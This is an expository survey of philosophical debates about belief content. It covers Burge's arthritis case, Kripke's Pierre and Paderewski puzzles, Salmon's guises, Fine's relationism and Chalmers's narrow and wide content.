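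Segal illustrates a problem with using the difference test to compare people. Thelma believes tigers are native to India, and Louise believes they are native to Africa. Fred agrees with Louise about "tigers", but he has also heard from Thelma about a striped cat from India called "panthera tigris", and he does not realise this is the Latin name for tigers. By the difference test, Fred has two concepts. His "tiger" concept seems to match Louise's, and his "panthera tigris" concept seems to match Thelma's. But if both match, Thelma's concept must differ from Louise's, although the two women disagree only about where tigers live.

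Segal sees no principled reason to accept one match and reject the other. He concludes that any conflict in belief makes at least a small difference to what he calls cognitive content, a kind of content that does not depend on society. He takes this notion from Brian Loar's reply to Burge. A follower of Burge can reject an earlier assumption in the argument, that Thelma, who knows the two names are equivalent, has a single concept for both. If synonyms can express different contents even for someone who knows they are synonyms, Thelma can share one concept with Louise and another with Fred. This reply would fail if Fred had heard the word "tiger" on two occasions and taken it for two words, because the community would then have only one word for his two concepts to match.

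### Whether the patient has the ordinary concept

Individualists can redescribe the patient's mistake as a mistake about language, saying that he really believes the word "arthritis" applies to the trouble in his thigh. He presumably does believe that, but he went to the doctor because of his leg, and he asks about his leg after the correction. Segal, who thinks that Burge's argument fails, observes that such a patient might say "I thought I had arthritis in my thigh, but I was wrong". The patient would then be crediting his earlier self with the ordinary concept, as most of us would. A belief about a word also can't replace his belief that his wrists hurt more than his ankles. The redescription helps even less with A, who knows exactly how people use the word "sofa".

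Perhaps the patient instead had a concept of his own, such as tharthritis, and his belief about his thigh was true. He would then have given up a true belief because he learned how other people talk. Sawyer objects that reinterpretations of this kind make psychological explanations less general. We say that many people see a doctor because they fear they have arthritis, without first checking that they would all agree on what counts as arthritis.

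The philosopher Kent Bach doubts that Burge's description makes sense. Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, quotes Bach's complaint that he can see how someone uses a word without fully understanding it, but not how anyone thinks with a concept they don't fully understand. For Bach, understanding a concept is just possessing it. Sawyer's distinction between applying a concept and explaining it partly answers him. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs sofas has a partial grasp of the concept, because he applies it wrongly. A applies it correctly but has a false theory of what sofas are, and both of them can still think about sofas.

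Burge does not rely on a sharp line between mistakes about concepts and mistakes about the world. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, quote his remark that notions such as incomplete understanding carry "little theoretical weight". He also says that the possibility of incomplete understanding is the key to the arthritis case. The two remarks are consistent, because the case only requires that we credit people with concepts they get partly wrong, and we do that all the time.

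Rattan, who defends incomplete understanding, raises a harder problem for Fregeans who accept it. On their view, nobody can rationally believe and doubt the same thought. Suppose that the concept of a valid argument is the same as the concept of an argument whose conclusion is true whenever its premises are. A student who incompletely understands validity might rationally doubt this analysis, while believing that an argument is valid if and only if it is valid. She would then believe and doubt the same thought. The sofa case suggests the reply that the concept and its analysis differ, because someone can rationally doubt that they match. The Fregean then has to accept that a correct analysis can be informative only if it uses a different concept from the one it analyses.

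Åsa Wikforss offers the individualist another strategy, which Sawyer examines in detail. Wikforss grants that the patient has the ordinary concept. But experts can be wrong, and if the patient is right to reject their definition, he has made no conceptual mistake. The two communities could have different theories of the same disease. The imagined community could even be our own in the future, after researchers discover that arthritis affects ligaments as well as joints.

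Sawyer replies that this confuses what the people in the story can know with what is true in it. They may be unable to tell whether the patient or the medical profession is wrong, but Burge stipulates that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. The strategy also fails for sofas, because the two communities in that case have theories about different objects. These replies succeed, but Wikforss's example shows that a difference in definition is not enough for a difference in concept, so Burge also needs the words to apply to different things.

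### McKinsey's objection

In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey (1993) argues that the arthritis case shows much less than philosophers suppose, even if Burge describes it correctly. McKinsey imagines Arthur, a specialist in joint disease whose community has no word for arthritis. Arthur has worked out the concept for himself, and his belief that arthritis is painful does not seem to depend on how anybody talks. The patient in Burge's case has a belief that depends on his community only because he has a poor grasp of the concept. A person can therefore believe that arthritis is painful either by fully understanding the concept or by belonging to a community with a word for it. An individualist can exclude the second way by adding "with complete understanding of the concepts involved" to any belief report.

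Burge also supported his general claim by reversing the first case. He started with someone who correctly understands "arthritis" and placed him in a community that uses the word more broadly, where he is surprised when his doctor tells him that he has "arthritis" in his thigh. According to Burge, neither the patient nor the doctor would have the notion of arthritis. McKinsey thinks that this is plainly false. Suppose the Society of Rheumatologists votes one evening to broaden the term, and everyone hears the news except one man who has gone to bed early. McKinsey thinks it would be absurd to say that this man wakes up without his concept of arthritis.

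The sleeper, however, learned the word from people who used it narrowly, and he still has that history when he wakes up, whereas the person in Burge's reversed case has lived among people who use it broadly. That person may have the community's concept and a false belief about it, or he may have formed the narrower concept himself, as Arthur did. We cannot tell which from the example, so McKinsey is right that it gives little support to a general conclusion. The sofa case gives more support because A's understanding is not faulty. Arthur is not a counterexample to anti-individualism, because the thesis is about many mental states, not all of them, and allows them to depend on relations to the physical world as well as to other speakers.

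McKinsey also offers another explanation of why it seems true that the patient, whom he calls Oscar, believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The report may just mean that, as regards arthritis, Oscar believes he has it in his thigh. Philosophers call this a de re report, which specifies what a belief is about but not how the believer thinks of it, as with Alfred and the apple. To support this reading, McKinsey puts Oscar in Arthur's community. Arthur describes the painful condition he is studying, and Oscar, a hypochondriac, bets that he has it in his thigh. We could report that Oscar believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although he lacks the concept and his language has no word for it. McKinsey's explanation covers this case, but Burge's does not, because it relies on the community having a word for arthritis.

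Burge had considered the de re reading and rejected it, holding that "arthritis" occurs obliquely in the report and describes the patient's own viewpoint. McKinsey rightly answers that whether the word occurs obliquely is the point in dispute. Burge has a better argument in *Other Bodies*, where he says that a report can relate someone to a kind of thing and also specify how the person thinks of it. We need to know how people think of things to explain what they do.

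McKinsey could say that Oscar thinks of arthritis as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". But few of us could define most of the words we use, so a very large number of ordinary beliefs would then include thoughts about words and experts. The de re reading is a serious alternative for the belief about the thigh, but it becomes less attractive the more beliefs it has to cover.

### Whether the patient has to defer

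Cappelen and Deutsch argue that it is a misreading of the arthritis case to say, as many do, that the patient's word means what it does because he defers to experts. The word "deference" does not occur in *Individualism and the Mental*, and the argument does not require the idea. Burge just stipulates that the patient's word has a different meaning in the second community. Cappelen and Deutsch show that the argument works just as well with an ordinary name and no experts. Max knows little about Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had received the name and taken the job, Max would have been thinking about the twin, although nothing inside Max would have been different.

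They also argue that deferring to experts about arthritis is a sensible way to learn about the disease but cannot give the word its meaning. The view they oppose requires speakers to intend to refer to whatever the experts refer to, which leaves open who counts as an expert. A leading authority on arthritis may speak only Mandarin. Another may have learned English late and wrongly think that "arthritis" covers other rheumatoid conditions. If we count only specialists who use the English word correctly, we have assumed the correct use that the experts were supposed to establish.

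People who do not defer to experts can still use the word "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine someone who mistakes a religious guru for the authority on arthritis, and someone who refuses on principle to defer to experts because they serve an unjust society. People can also use a name without meeting a weaker requirement of Kripke's, that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Suppose an anarchist who has vowed never to have such an intention hears that the neighbours' noisy baby is called Alpha. When he complains that Alpha makes a ruckus at night, he is still talking about the baby. If this is right, a language model's lack of any intention to defer would not by itself prevent its words from referring.

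Burge's texts support Cappelen and Deutsch's reading. In the sofa case, A is still thinking about sofas even though he rejects what the most competent speakers say about them.

It does seem to matter, though, that the patient accepts the doctor's correction. Had he insisted that he had always used "arthritis" for whatever was wrong with his leg, we would hesitate to say that he had a false belief about arthritis. Cappelen and Deutsch can accept this. In an example of Kripke's, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. Perhaps a decision like that can cut a word off from its earlier use, but it does not follow that speakers need a special intention to keep the connection. On this view, the patient's willingness to accept correction is evidence that he was using the shared word all along, but it did not give the word its meaning.

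## The Russellian view: one content, believed in two ways

Russellians agree that Lois Lane takes different attitudes to "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong", but they think the two sentences have the same content. The view is named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that what we believe can contain the objects themselves that it is about. *Comment on David Chalmers' "Probability and Propositions"* gives the example "Bill Clinton smokes", whose content consists of Clinton himself and the property of smoking. If a name contributes only the object it names, as Mill thought, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" have the same content, which consists of Venus and the property of being bright.

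### The case for bearers alone

One argument for this view is that senses are hard to find for most names. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, grants that senses look plausible for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", since people identified the planet by where it appeared in the evening and in the morning. But "Cicero" and "Tully" are just two names for one Roman orator. Kripke knows of no convention that attaches a description to one name and not the other, so a difference in public senses can't explain why someone might accept "Cicero was bald" and reject "Tully was bald".

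Kripke's main objection to the suggestion that each speaker attaches a private description to each name is that most people have no description specific enough. If you ask them who Cicero was, they will say "a famous Roman orator", and they would say the same of Tully, if anything. Many people could describe the physicists Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann only as leading theoretical physicists, yet they can wonder whether these are two physicists or one. Their descriptions are the same, so a difference in descriptions can't explain why the question is open to them.

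This argument does not affect Fregeans who, like Evans, deny that senses must be descriptions. They can say that the person has two bodies of information with separate sources. Kripke's other consideration, about how people learn names, applies to these Fregeans too. We count a learner as using "Cicero" correctly once she uses it for the man other speakers call by that name, whatever else she believes about him. If preserving the reference is enough for correct use, a name seems to contribute only its reference. However, speakers could pass on only a name's reference while each thinks of its bearer in a particular way.

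### Belief under a guise

Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, turns the Russellian view into a theory of belief. Belief looks like a relation between a person and a content. Salmon adds a third item, a guise, which is the way the person takes the content. He writes BEL(A, p, x) when person A inwardly agrees to content p, taking it by means of guise x. Three conditions connect this relation to ordinary belief:

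- A believes p if and only if there is some guise x by which A is familiar with p, and BEL(A, p, x).
- A may believe p in this way without agreeing to p under every guise by which A is familiar with it.
- A withholds belief from p if and only if there is some guise x by which A is familiar with p, and not BEL(A, p, x).

On the Russellian view, a person can both believe a content and withhold belief from it, by agreeing to it under one guise but not under another. A person fails to believe a content only if they agree to it under no guise. Lois believes that Superman is strong, because she agrees to this content when it is put in those words. She also disbelieves it, because she rejects the same content when it is put as "Clark Kent is strong". She even believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she agrees that "Superman is Superman", which has the same content.

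Salmon leaves largely open what guises are, but he holds that a fully rational person who takes conflicting attitudes to p and q must take p and q by different guises, even if they are the same content. He therefore rejects step 4 of the Fregean argument, which says that nobody rational and attentive believes and doubts one content at the same time. He accepts only that nobody rational does so under the same guise. He can accept that Lois is rational, understands both sentences, believes what one expresses and disbelieves what the other expresses. He infers from this that the guises differ, whereas someone applying the difference test would infer that the contents differ.

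Unlike a sense, a guise is neither part of what a person thinks nor what determines which object she is thinking about. Salmon allows that two people with exactly similar brains could take different objects in the same way, so something outside their minds must determine which object each is thinking about.

### Why true reports sound false

On Salmon's theory, "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true. Nearly everyone would deny it, so he has to explain their mistake. People may confuse the report with the claim that Lois believes the sentence "Clark Kent is strong" to be true. But people who distinguish the two claims still deny the report. Salmon thinks they notice that she rejects the sentence and wrongly infer that she does not agree to its content under any guise. He adds that when someone has mistaken one content for two, we customarily choose our names to convey how the person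 takes it, but that this information is not part of what the report means.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that people who deny such reports believe what they say, so they are not knowingly using a false sentence to hint at something true. Salmon agrees, but argues that speakers can mistake what a belief report usually conveys for what it means. They can make the same mistake with "Jane became pregnant and she got married", which normally conveys that the pregnancy came first. Someone who knows that the wedding came first might call the sentence false, although strictly it means only that both things happened.

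Salmon also argues that the way Lois takes a content is not part of what the report means. Suppose Floyd claims that Superman is mild-mannered, and Lois believes anything Floyd says about Superman. It follows that Lois believes that Superman is mild-mannered. But the premises include only which contents she believes, so the conclusion can't include how she takes them. This is a good argument against theories that add a guise to the meaning of the report, but it is weaker against Frege, because if Floyd expresses a Fregean thought and Lois believes all the thoughts he expresses, the conclusion follows on Frege's theory too.

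Reports by well-informed people are harder for Salmon to explain. Floyd knows that Clark Kent is Superman. He believes that Lois does not realise that Clark Kent is Superman, but that she does realise that Superman is Superman. On Salmon's view these two beliefs contradict each other, although Floyd knows there is only one man. Salmon replies that Floyd has mistaken one content for two, since he regards the fact that Superman is Superman as trivial and the fact that Clark Kent is Superman as informative.

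Salmon says the same about Burge. Sasha thinks that ketchup and catsup are different condiments, because he has seen people eat one at lunch and the other at breakfast. Burge, who knows that the words are synonyms, would say that Sasha believes that ketchup is a sandwich condiment but does not believe that catsup is. Salmon concludes that Burge has contradictory beliefs about Sasha. This is consistent with the rest of Salmon's theory, but it means that contradictory beliefs are common even among people who know all the relevant facts.

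### Kripke's puzzle

The argument against Mill from Lois's beliefs combined disquotation with the rule that co-referring names can be swapped. Kripke derives the same problem without swapping names, using only disquotation and the principle that a true sentence remains true when translated into another language.

Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French and hears that a city called Londres is beautiful. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where he picks up English from neighbours who know no French. He never realises that London is Londres.

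1. Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true.
4. After learning English, Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty". He still assents to "Londres est jolie".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
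6. So Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty.
7. Anyone who reasons well is in a position to notice contradictory beliefs and correct them.
8. Pierre reasons as well as any logician, but he could not discover by reasoning that either belief is false.

The last three steps can't all be true. A stronger version adds the companion principle about lack of assent. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But by step 3 he does believe it, so our own description of Pierre is now contradictory.

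Kripke argues that we can't easily withdraw any of these reports. Before Pierre left France, he was like other French people who had heard good things about London. If his later move could show that he had never believed London was pretty, we could not safely attribute such beliefs to anyone who speaks only French. He has not changed his mind, because he still stands by what he said in French. And he uses the word "London" just as his neighbours do.

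In *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Sider sets this argument beside the one about Lois. Their opening steps are almost the same, except that one sentence is in French. Kripke concludes that we can't blame Mill's view for an absurdity that arises without it. This conclusion removes an objection to Mill's view but doesn't show that the view is right.

A Fregean might blame the translation, arguing that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre. Kripke's second version, described in *Disquotation and Proper Names* (Jacobson-Horowitz, 2005), needs no translation. Peter learns of a pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he learns of a Polish national leader called Paderewski, takes him to be someone else and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the leader were the same man, so disquotation alone implies that Peter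 has contradictory beliefs.

Fregeans can say that "Paderewski" has two senses for Peter. But the difference test compares two sentences, and here one sentence, "Paderewski had musical talent", would have to express two contents for the same person. We could not tell from the sentence alone which content Peter was accepting or rejecting.

### What assent shows

In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Salmon accepts the disquotation principle that sincere assent shows belief but rejects the one that a lack of assent shows a lack of belief. Together, the two principles lead to a contradiction in Pierre's case. If Salmon is right, "yes" is good evidence that someone believes a content, but "no" shows only that the person does not agree to it under the guise the question brings to mind.

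Salmon defends the first principle by defining its terms. A normal speaker takes a sentence to express what it actually expresses in the language, and someone assents sincerely when she assents because she believes what she takes the sentence to express. So a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence, on reflection and in normal circumstances, believes its content.

Kripke could accept these definitions and still doubt that there is a definite content for Pierre to believe. According to Salmon, Kripke favours the view that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is neither true nor false, because our practice of reporting beliefs breaks down in such cases. Salmon replies that this would mean denying that Pierre is a normal speaker of French, which is hard to accept when Pierre speaks it as well as anyone else.

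On any of these accounts, a questioner has to know how the person understands the question. If someone asks Peter whether Paderewski had musical talent, his answer will depend on which of the two supposed men he has in mind. Conflicting answers would not show that he reasons badly. The same caution applies to a language model that answers one question differently in French and English.

### Replies to the puzzle

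Salmon accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs but denies that he is in a position to notice this. Pierre knows that he believes London is pretty, and he knows that this content contradicts the claim that London is not pretty. But he knows the first when he takes the content in the way he learned in France, and the second when he takes it in the way he learned in England. He can't combine these two pieces of knowledge because he does not recognise the content as the same.

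Kripke strengthens the objection by changing what Pierre says in France to the French for "If New York is pretty, London is pretty too". In England, Pierre comes to believe that London is not pretty. Together the two claims imply that New York is not pretty, yet Pierre would commit a fallacy if he drew that conclusion. Salmon agrees, and infers that a rational person is not always justified in drawing an obvious consequence of what she believes, even if she knows that it follows. She must also take the contents in ways that let her see the connection. Fregeans can keep the simpler rule that she is always justified, because on their view Pierre's premises do not share a content about London.

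The philosopher Robert Brandom rejects disquotation for at least some uses of names. He compares names to pronouns. If a speaker uses "it" twice, we can't tell by logic alone whether both uses refer to the same thing, so we have to trace each one back. Jacobson-Horowitz objects that this explains why Peter fails to realise that he has heard of one man, not two, but not why we go wrong when we report his beliefs in his own words. According to Jacobson-Horowitz, we go wrong because such reports reflect only what the names refer to and leave out a further difference in content.

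*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre and some reason to think he has neither. This avoids the contradiction, but it would be odd if Pierre had lost a belief about London just by learning English. Graeme Forbes, in an abstract that the Logic Museum reproduces, holds that the puzzle is only about the difficulty of reporting a confused person's beliefs to others. Kripke himself says that we can easily describe all the relevant facts in other terms. That makes Forbes's diagnosis attractive, but we would still need to know what Pierre believes.

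### Fine's relationism

Kit Fine's semantic relationism is a position between Frege's and Salmon's. In *Semantic relationism*, Fine (2009) proposes that two expressions or thoughts can stand in a relation, called coordination, that does not depend on what each represents by itself. Roughly, two thoughts are coordinated when they represent their object as the same.

On Fine's view, as Dumitru describes it, names work like variables in algebra. By itself, *x* does the same job as *y*, since either can stand for any number. But "*x* = *x*" is always true and "*x* = *y*" is not, so the difference appears only when we consider the two letters together. Similarly, "Cicero" and "Tully" each contribute only the man to a sentence's content. The two occurrences of the name in "Cicero is Cicero" are coordinated, while the names in "Cicero is Tully" are not, so only the second sentence can be informative.

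As *Kit Fine's Denial of Compositionality* (2009) explains, Fine can then keep Mill's view of names while accepting that the two identity sentences differ in meaning, but he has to change the usual principle that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Schwarz, in *Fine on Frege's Puzzle*, describes the solution as a restriction of that principle. Pickel and Rabern, in *Does semantic relationism solve Frege's puzzle?*, argue that Fine needs to add a record of which occurrences are coordinated to the structure of the sentence, and that the usual principle holds once he does.

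Relationism suits Peter's case well because it does not require two senses of "Paderewski". His two beliefs are about the same man but are not coordinated. Heck explained Fred's beliefs about Twain and Clemens in much the same way, and Wezenberg (2014), in *The Content and Nature of Thought*, discusses Heck's formal relations as a forerunner of relationism. Heck keeps these relations out of content, whereas Fine makes them part of meaning.

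"Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are more difficult for Fine, because each contains only one name. On his view, they do not differ when taken separately. The difference has to come from the thinker's other thoughts, such as her belief that Hesperus is a planet, which may be coordinated with the first but not the second. A Russellian can reply that this is a fact about whether she recognises the planet and need not be part of the meaning of her words.

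### Why content might seem to differ

Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, argues that the Russellian view seems so implausible because the way we learn words gives us a false impression of what content is. On his view, a mental symbol has its content because it stands in a suitable causal or informational relation to something in the world. Other people help to establish this relation, often by teaching us inferences. A parent might tell a child that a wolf is like a dog but wilder. The comparison helps the child to recognise wolves and form a symbol for them, but it does not become part of the symbol's content.

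Inferences are so useful in learning that we come to treat them as part of the content. Children probably also rely on the rule that if adults draw different inferences from two words, the words refer to different things. The rule usually works, but it can mislead. Rupert describes a child who has learned about uncles in one setting and brothers in another, and so won't accept that Uncle Henry is Daddy's brother. Rupert thinks philosophers make a similar mistake when they conclude that "Twain" and "Clemens" differ in content because people draw different inferences from them.

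Burge and Rupert therefore give society different roles. Burge holds that a community's use of a word partly fixes what its members believe, whereas Rupert holds that other people help bring a learner into contact with things, and that this contact fixes the content.

If Rupert is right about learning, we would probably feel that the contents differ even if they were the same. That weakens the feeling as evidence, but it does not show that the contents are the same. Rupert relies on a causal theory of content to show that, and he does not defend the theory at length. The Fregean argument from Fred's grief and Sally's behaviour does not depend on the feeling, so Rupert still has to explain what people do.

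### What content still explains

If Lois's behaviour depends on how she takes a content, it may seem that only guises, and not the content, explain what she does. Rupert answers with the example of a crowd facing a super-villain while Clark Kent stands nearby with a television crew. Many people in the crowd wish Superman were there, but they do not know Kent's secret and run away. On the Russellian view, they want Superman's help and believe he is present, yet they do not ask him for it.

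Rupert explains this with mental symbols, which he calls vehicles and which play the role of guises. Each person has two vehicles for the same man but does not treat them as standing for the same man. Seeing the reporter activates only one vehicle, which is connected with beliefs that he is mild-mannered and weak. Those beliefs lead the person to run.

This explanation does not require everyone in the crowd to have the same vehicles. Such a requirement would be hard to meet, because no two brains are alike and there is no accepted way to match symbols between people. Rupert borrows a solution from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that each person needs only some pair of unlinked vehicles for the same thing. The people who run share beliefs with the same contents, such as that this man is weak and that weak people are no use against super-villains, and these contents explain why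 they act alike despite their different brains.

Content also helps to explain why our actions fit the world. In Rupert's example, Jill meets Jack on Tuesday and greets him in the street on Saturday. Something in her mind, active on both days, is related to Jack and not to the hundreds of other people she passes. We need that relation to explain why she greets the right person. Russellian contents are also easy to share. Someone who has read one novel by Rosamond Smith can believe exactly what Sally believes about her, which is hard to guarantee if contents depend on every inference a person would draw.

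The drawback is that general laws about belief and desire will have exceptions. People who want Superman's help and believe that he is present normally ask for it, but not if they have two unlinked vehicles for him. Heck objected that such exceptions leave psychology unable to explain how people discover identities. Rupert can explain a discovery as the linking of two vehicles, but this explanation appeals to symbols rather than content.

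Rupert admits that in some possible cases only the symbols would explain the behaviour, because everything connected with one vehicle would have the same content as what is connected with the other. He doubts that there are realistic examples. Kripke's speaker who thinks of both Cicero and Tully as "a famous Roman orator" comes close, although she knows that the names are different words. She might say yes when asked whether Cicero was bald and no when asked whether Tully was. If she associates nothing else with either name, her beliefs about the man himself give her no reason to treat the questions differently, so the Russellian has to explain her answers by the separate symbols and the words connected with them.

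## The two-content view: a shared content and an internal one

When someone answers the same question differently for "Cicero" and for "Tully", Russellians attribute this to something other than content, while other philosophers attribute it to a difference in a second kind of content. On the latter view, many beliefs have both a wide content, which depends on the believer's surroundings, and a narrow content, which depends only on the believer's internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains that an exact duplicate of a person would share the narrow contents of that person's beliefs, however different the duplicate's surroundings were.

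Adam on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth have beliefs with the same narrow contents but different wide contents, because different liquids fill their rivers. Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent have the same wide content but different narrow contents. The two-content view can therefore accept both Burge's conclusion about communities and Frege's conclusion about names, by applying Burge's to wide content and Frege's to narrow content.

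### Loar's argument

The American philosopher Brian Loar argued for this view in "Social Content and Psychological Content" (1988). He distinguished a belief's social content, which a that-clause captures and which depends on the public meanings of words, from its psychological content, which is how the believer conceives things. He argued against a principle quoted in Pitt's *Loar's Compromised Internalism*. Roughly, the principle is that if two belief reports use the same general term in an opaque context and are otherwise alike, the beliefs they report have the same psychological content.

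Loar's counterexample is Paul, who wrongly thinks that "cat" names two kinds of animal and has a separate concept for each. Nobody else knows about his mistake. When he says something about cats, his hearers report his belief using "cat" as they understand it, and Loar takes their reports to be true. If Paul believes that each supposed kind is furry, then "Paul believes that cats are furry" is true of two beliefs, which lead him to different conclusions. He might even believe that cats have tails, thinking of one kind, and that cats do not have tails, thinking of the other. Loar denies that this makes him irrational, because Paul's two ways of conceiving cats do not conflict.

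The converse case is the patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. We report his belief with the word "arthritis" and his counterpart's belief with "tharthritis", but the two men conceive of their condition in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Loar held that people who conceive things in the same way share psychological contents. So beliefs with the same psychological content can be correctly reported with different that-clauses. If Loar is right, Burge's thought experiment shows that social content depends on the community, but not that psychological content does.

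Paul's case shows that a that-clause can leave out differences that matter to what someone infers and does. It does not show that what the clause leaves out is independent of the person's surroundings, since Paul may have needed contact with cats, or with people who talk about them, to form either concept. The converse case would show that independence, but only if the patient and his counterpart conceive of their condition in the same way, which Burge denies.

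Loar also thought that-clauses could not state psychological contents. Pitt finds this implausible, because a speaker who fully grasps the public meaning of a sentence should be able to use it to say exactly what she thinks. McKinsey similarly holds that some belief reports attribute narrow contents, namely those whose words all have narrow meanings.

Pitt's main objection is that Loar gives a single belief two contents that can contradict each other. In his version of the example, one of Paul's "cat" concepts represents a giant salamander that looks like a cat. Paul mutters that the cat next door is stalking crickets, and his aunt Lydia reports that he believes there is a cat in the neighbours' yard. If her report is literally true, Paul's belief has the social content that a feline mammal is there and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there, though Paul knows nothing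 can be both a mammal and an amphibian.

### Two ways of considering a possibility

In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) gives a more precise version of the view that also offers an answer to this objection. He constructs the two contents as follows.

1. Begin with what a thinker cannot rule out by reasoning alone. Nobody can work out from an armchair that water is H2O, so in this sense it is possible that water is XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth.
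2. Fill in every detail of such a possibility, and mark one person and one time in it as the thinker's own position. The result is a scenario. The mark matters because a world might contain one planet with H2O in its rivers and another with XYZ, and the thinker could not tell what water was without knowing which planet she was on.
3. Suppose that the scenario is how things really are, and ask what the term stands for. This is considering the scenario as actual. If the liquid in the rivers and taps is XYZ, then water is XYZ.
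4. Do the same for every scenario. The resulting function from scenarios to objects or substances is the term's epistemic intension. For a whole thought, the function gives "true" or "false". This is the narrow content.
5. Now keep the facts about the real world fixed, and ask what the term would have stood for if things had been different. This is considering a possibility as counterfactual. Given that water is in fact H2O, Kripke and Putnam hold that XYZ would not have been water even if it had filled the rivers. The function that records these answers is the subjunctive intension, which is often wide.

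Chalmers (1995), in *The Components of Content (1995 version)*, derives both functions from a single one. Let F(v, w) be what a term stands for in world w if scenario v turns out to be actual, and let a be the scenario that really is actual. Ignoring the marked person and time in the second place, the two intensions are:

- epistemic intension: f₁(v) = F(v, v)
- subjunctive intension: f₂(w) = F(a, w)

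At the actual world, a belief's two contents both have the value F(a, a). They therefore always agree on whether the belief is in fact true, though they can differ about other possibilities.

This agreement answers Pitt. If Paul relies on other people to settle what "cat" applies to, the narrow content of his belief is about whatever they call cats, and he is just mistaken in thinking that some of those animals are amphibians. If he does not rely on them, both the narrow and wide contents of his belief are about salamanders, and his aunt has misreported it. Either way, no single belief has both a true content and a false one.

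### Hesperus and Phosphorus in three scenarios

The epistemic intension of "Hesperus" picks out, roughly, the bright body that appears at a certain place in the evening sky, and that of "Phosphorus" picks out the bright body that appears in the morning. The table applies these rules to three scenarios, each considered as actual.

| Scenario | "Hesperus" picks out | "Phosphorus" picks out | "Hesperus is Phosphorus" |
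|---|---|---|---|
| Venus appears in the evening and in the morning | Venus | Venus | True |
| Venus appears in the evening and Mars in the morning | Venus | Mars | False |
| Mars appears in the evening and in the morning | Mars | Mars | True |

The top row describes the real world, where both names stand for Venus. An ancient astronomer could not rule out the middle row by reasoning alone, so she learned something when she found out that Hesperus is Phosphorus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is true in every row, so nobody learns anything from it. In the bottom row both names stand for Mars, so neither name's narrow content is tied to Venus in particular.

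When we instead consider the same three situations as counterfactual, both names pick out Venus in every row. If Mars had appeared in the evening, for example, people would have seen Mars there, not Hesperus. The two names therefore have the same wide content.

Pierre's beliefs about London work in the same way. Chalmers describes a scenario in which "Londres" names a beautiful city far away, perhaps in India, and "London" names an ugly city where Pierre lives. Both of Pierre's beliefs are true in this scenario, so their narrow contents are compatible, although their wide contents contradict each other. Since rationality depends on narrow content, Pierre has not reasoned badly.

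This account also covers people who know nothing that would distinguish two things, such as Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech. Chalmers suggests that for such a person "elm" picks out whatever the people around them call "elm", and likewise for "beech". By the same rule, "Cicero" and "Tully" have different narrow contents for someone who would describe both as a famous Roman orator.

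Chalmers treats "arthritis" similarly. For both the patient and his counterpart, the thought about the thigh is true in scenarios where the local word "arthritis" covers a disease that can occur in the thigh, and false where it does not. The two men therefore share a narrow content. This assumes that the patient intends to use the word as others do, and Cappelen and Deutsch deny that such an intention is necessary. But Chalmers does not need the assumption in every case, because he allows that an intension may include a causal link between the thinker and what they are thinking about. An intension could therefore presumably cover speakers who refuse to defer to anyone.

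### What each content explains

In an example Chalmers takes from the philosopher David Kaplan, a man's trousers catch fire while someone else watches. Both believe, of the same man, that his trousers are on fire, so their beliefs have the same wide content, but only the man himself jumps into a river. Two people who each think "I am hungry" have beliefs with different wide contents, since each belief is about a different person, but the beliefs share a narrow content, and both people look for food.

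Chalmers tests which content affects behaviour by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If the film star Cary Grant were a hoax by animators, a fan's beliefs about him would lack their usual wide content, but she would still go to his films. If Grant were real and she heard that a film starred Archie Leach, his original name, she might stay at home, although the wide content would be the same as if she had heard "Cary Grant".

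Wide content matters more than narrow content for communication, because users of a name often think of its bearer in very different ways and so share only the wide content. This partly answers the worry that people cannot share finely divided contents. Chalmers adds that narrow contents do not usually change when someone learns something new. A new belief changes which scenarios the person thinks might be their own, but not usually what they would conclude if a given scenario were actual.

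On his account, belief reports attribute a mixture of the two. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true only if she has a belief with the right wide content and thinks of Kent in a suitable way, for example as the reporter with glasses rather than as the man in the cape. What counts as suitable is vague and varies with context. Both of Pierre's ways of thinking of London are suitable for the name "London", so both reports about him are true.

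Some reports seem to leave open how the person thinks of the object. We might explain that Bev went to the pub because she wanted to see Smith and believed that Smith was there. Chalmers points out that this explanation fails if she wants to see Batman and does not know that he is Smith. He concludes that when we give the explanation, we assume the same narrow content for Smith in both her desire and her belief. Heck could reply that the desire and the belief only have to be formally related, and the example does not decide between the two views.

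### Burge's resistance

The best-known argument for narrow content is that duplicates would do the same things in the same circumstances, so whatever causally explains their behaviour must be something they share. To show why the circumstances must be the same, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon with someone who cannot lift it on Earth. This does not make the astronaut stronger, because a fair comparison puts both people in the same place.

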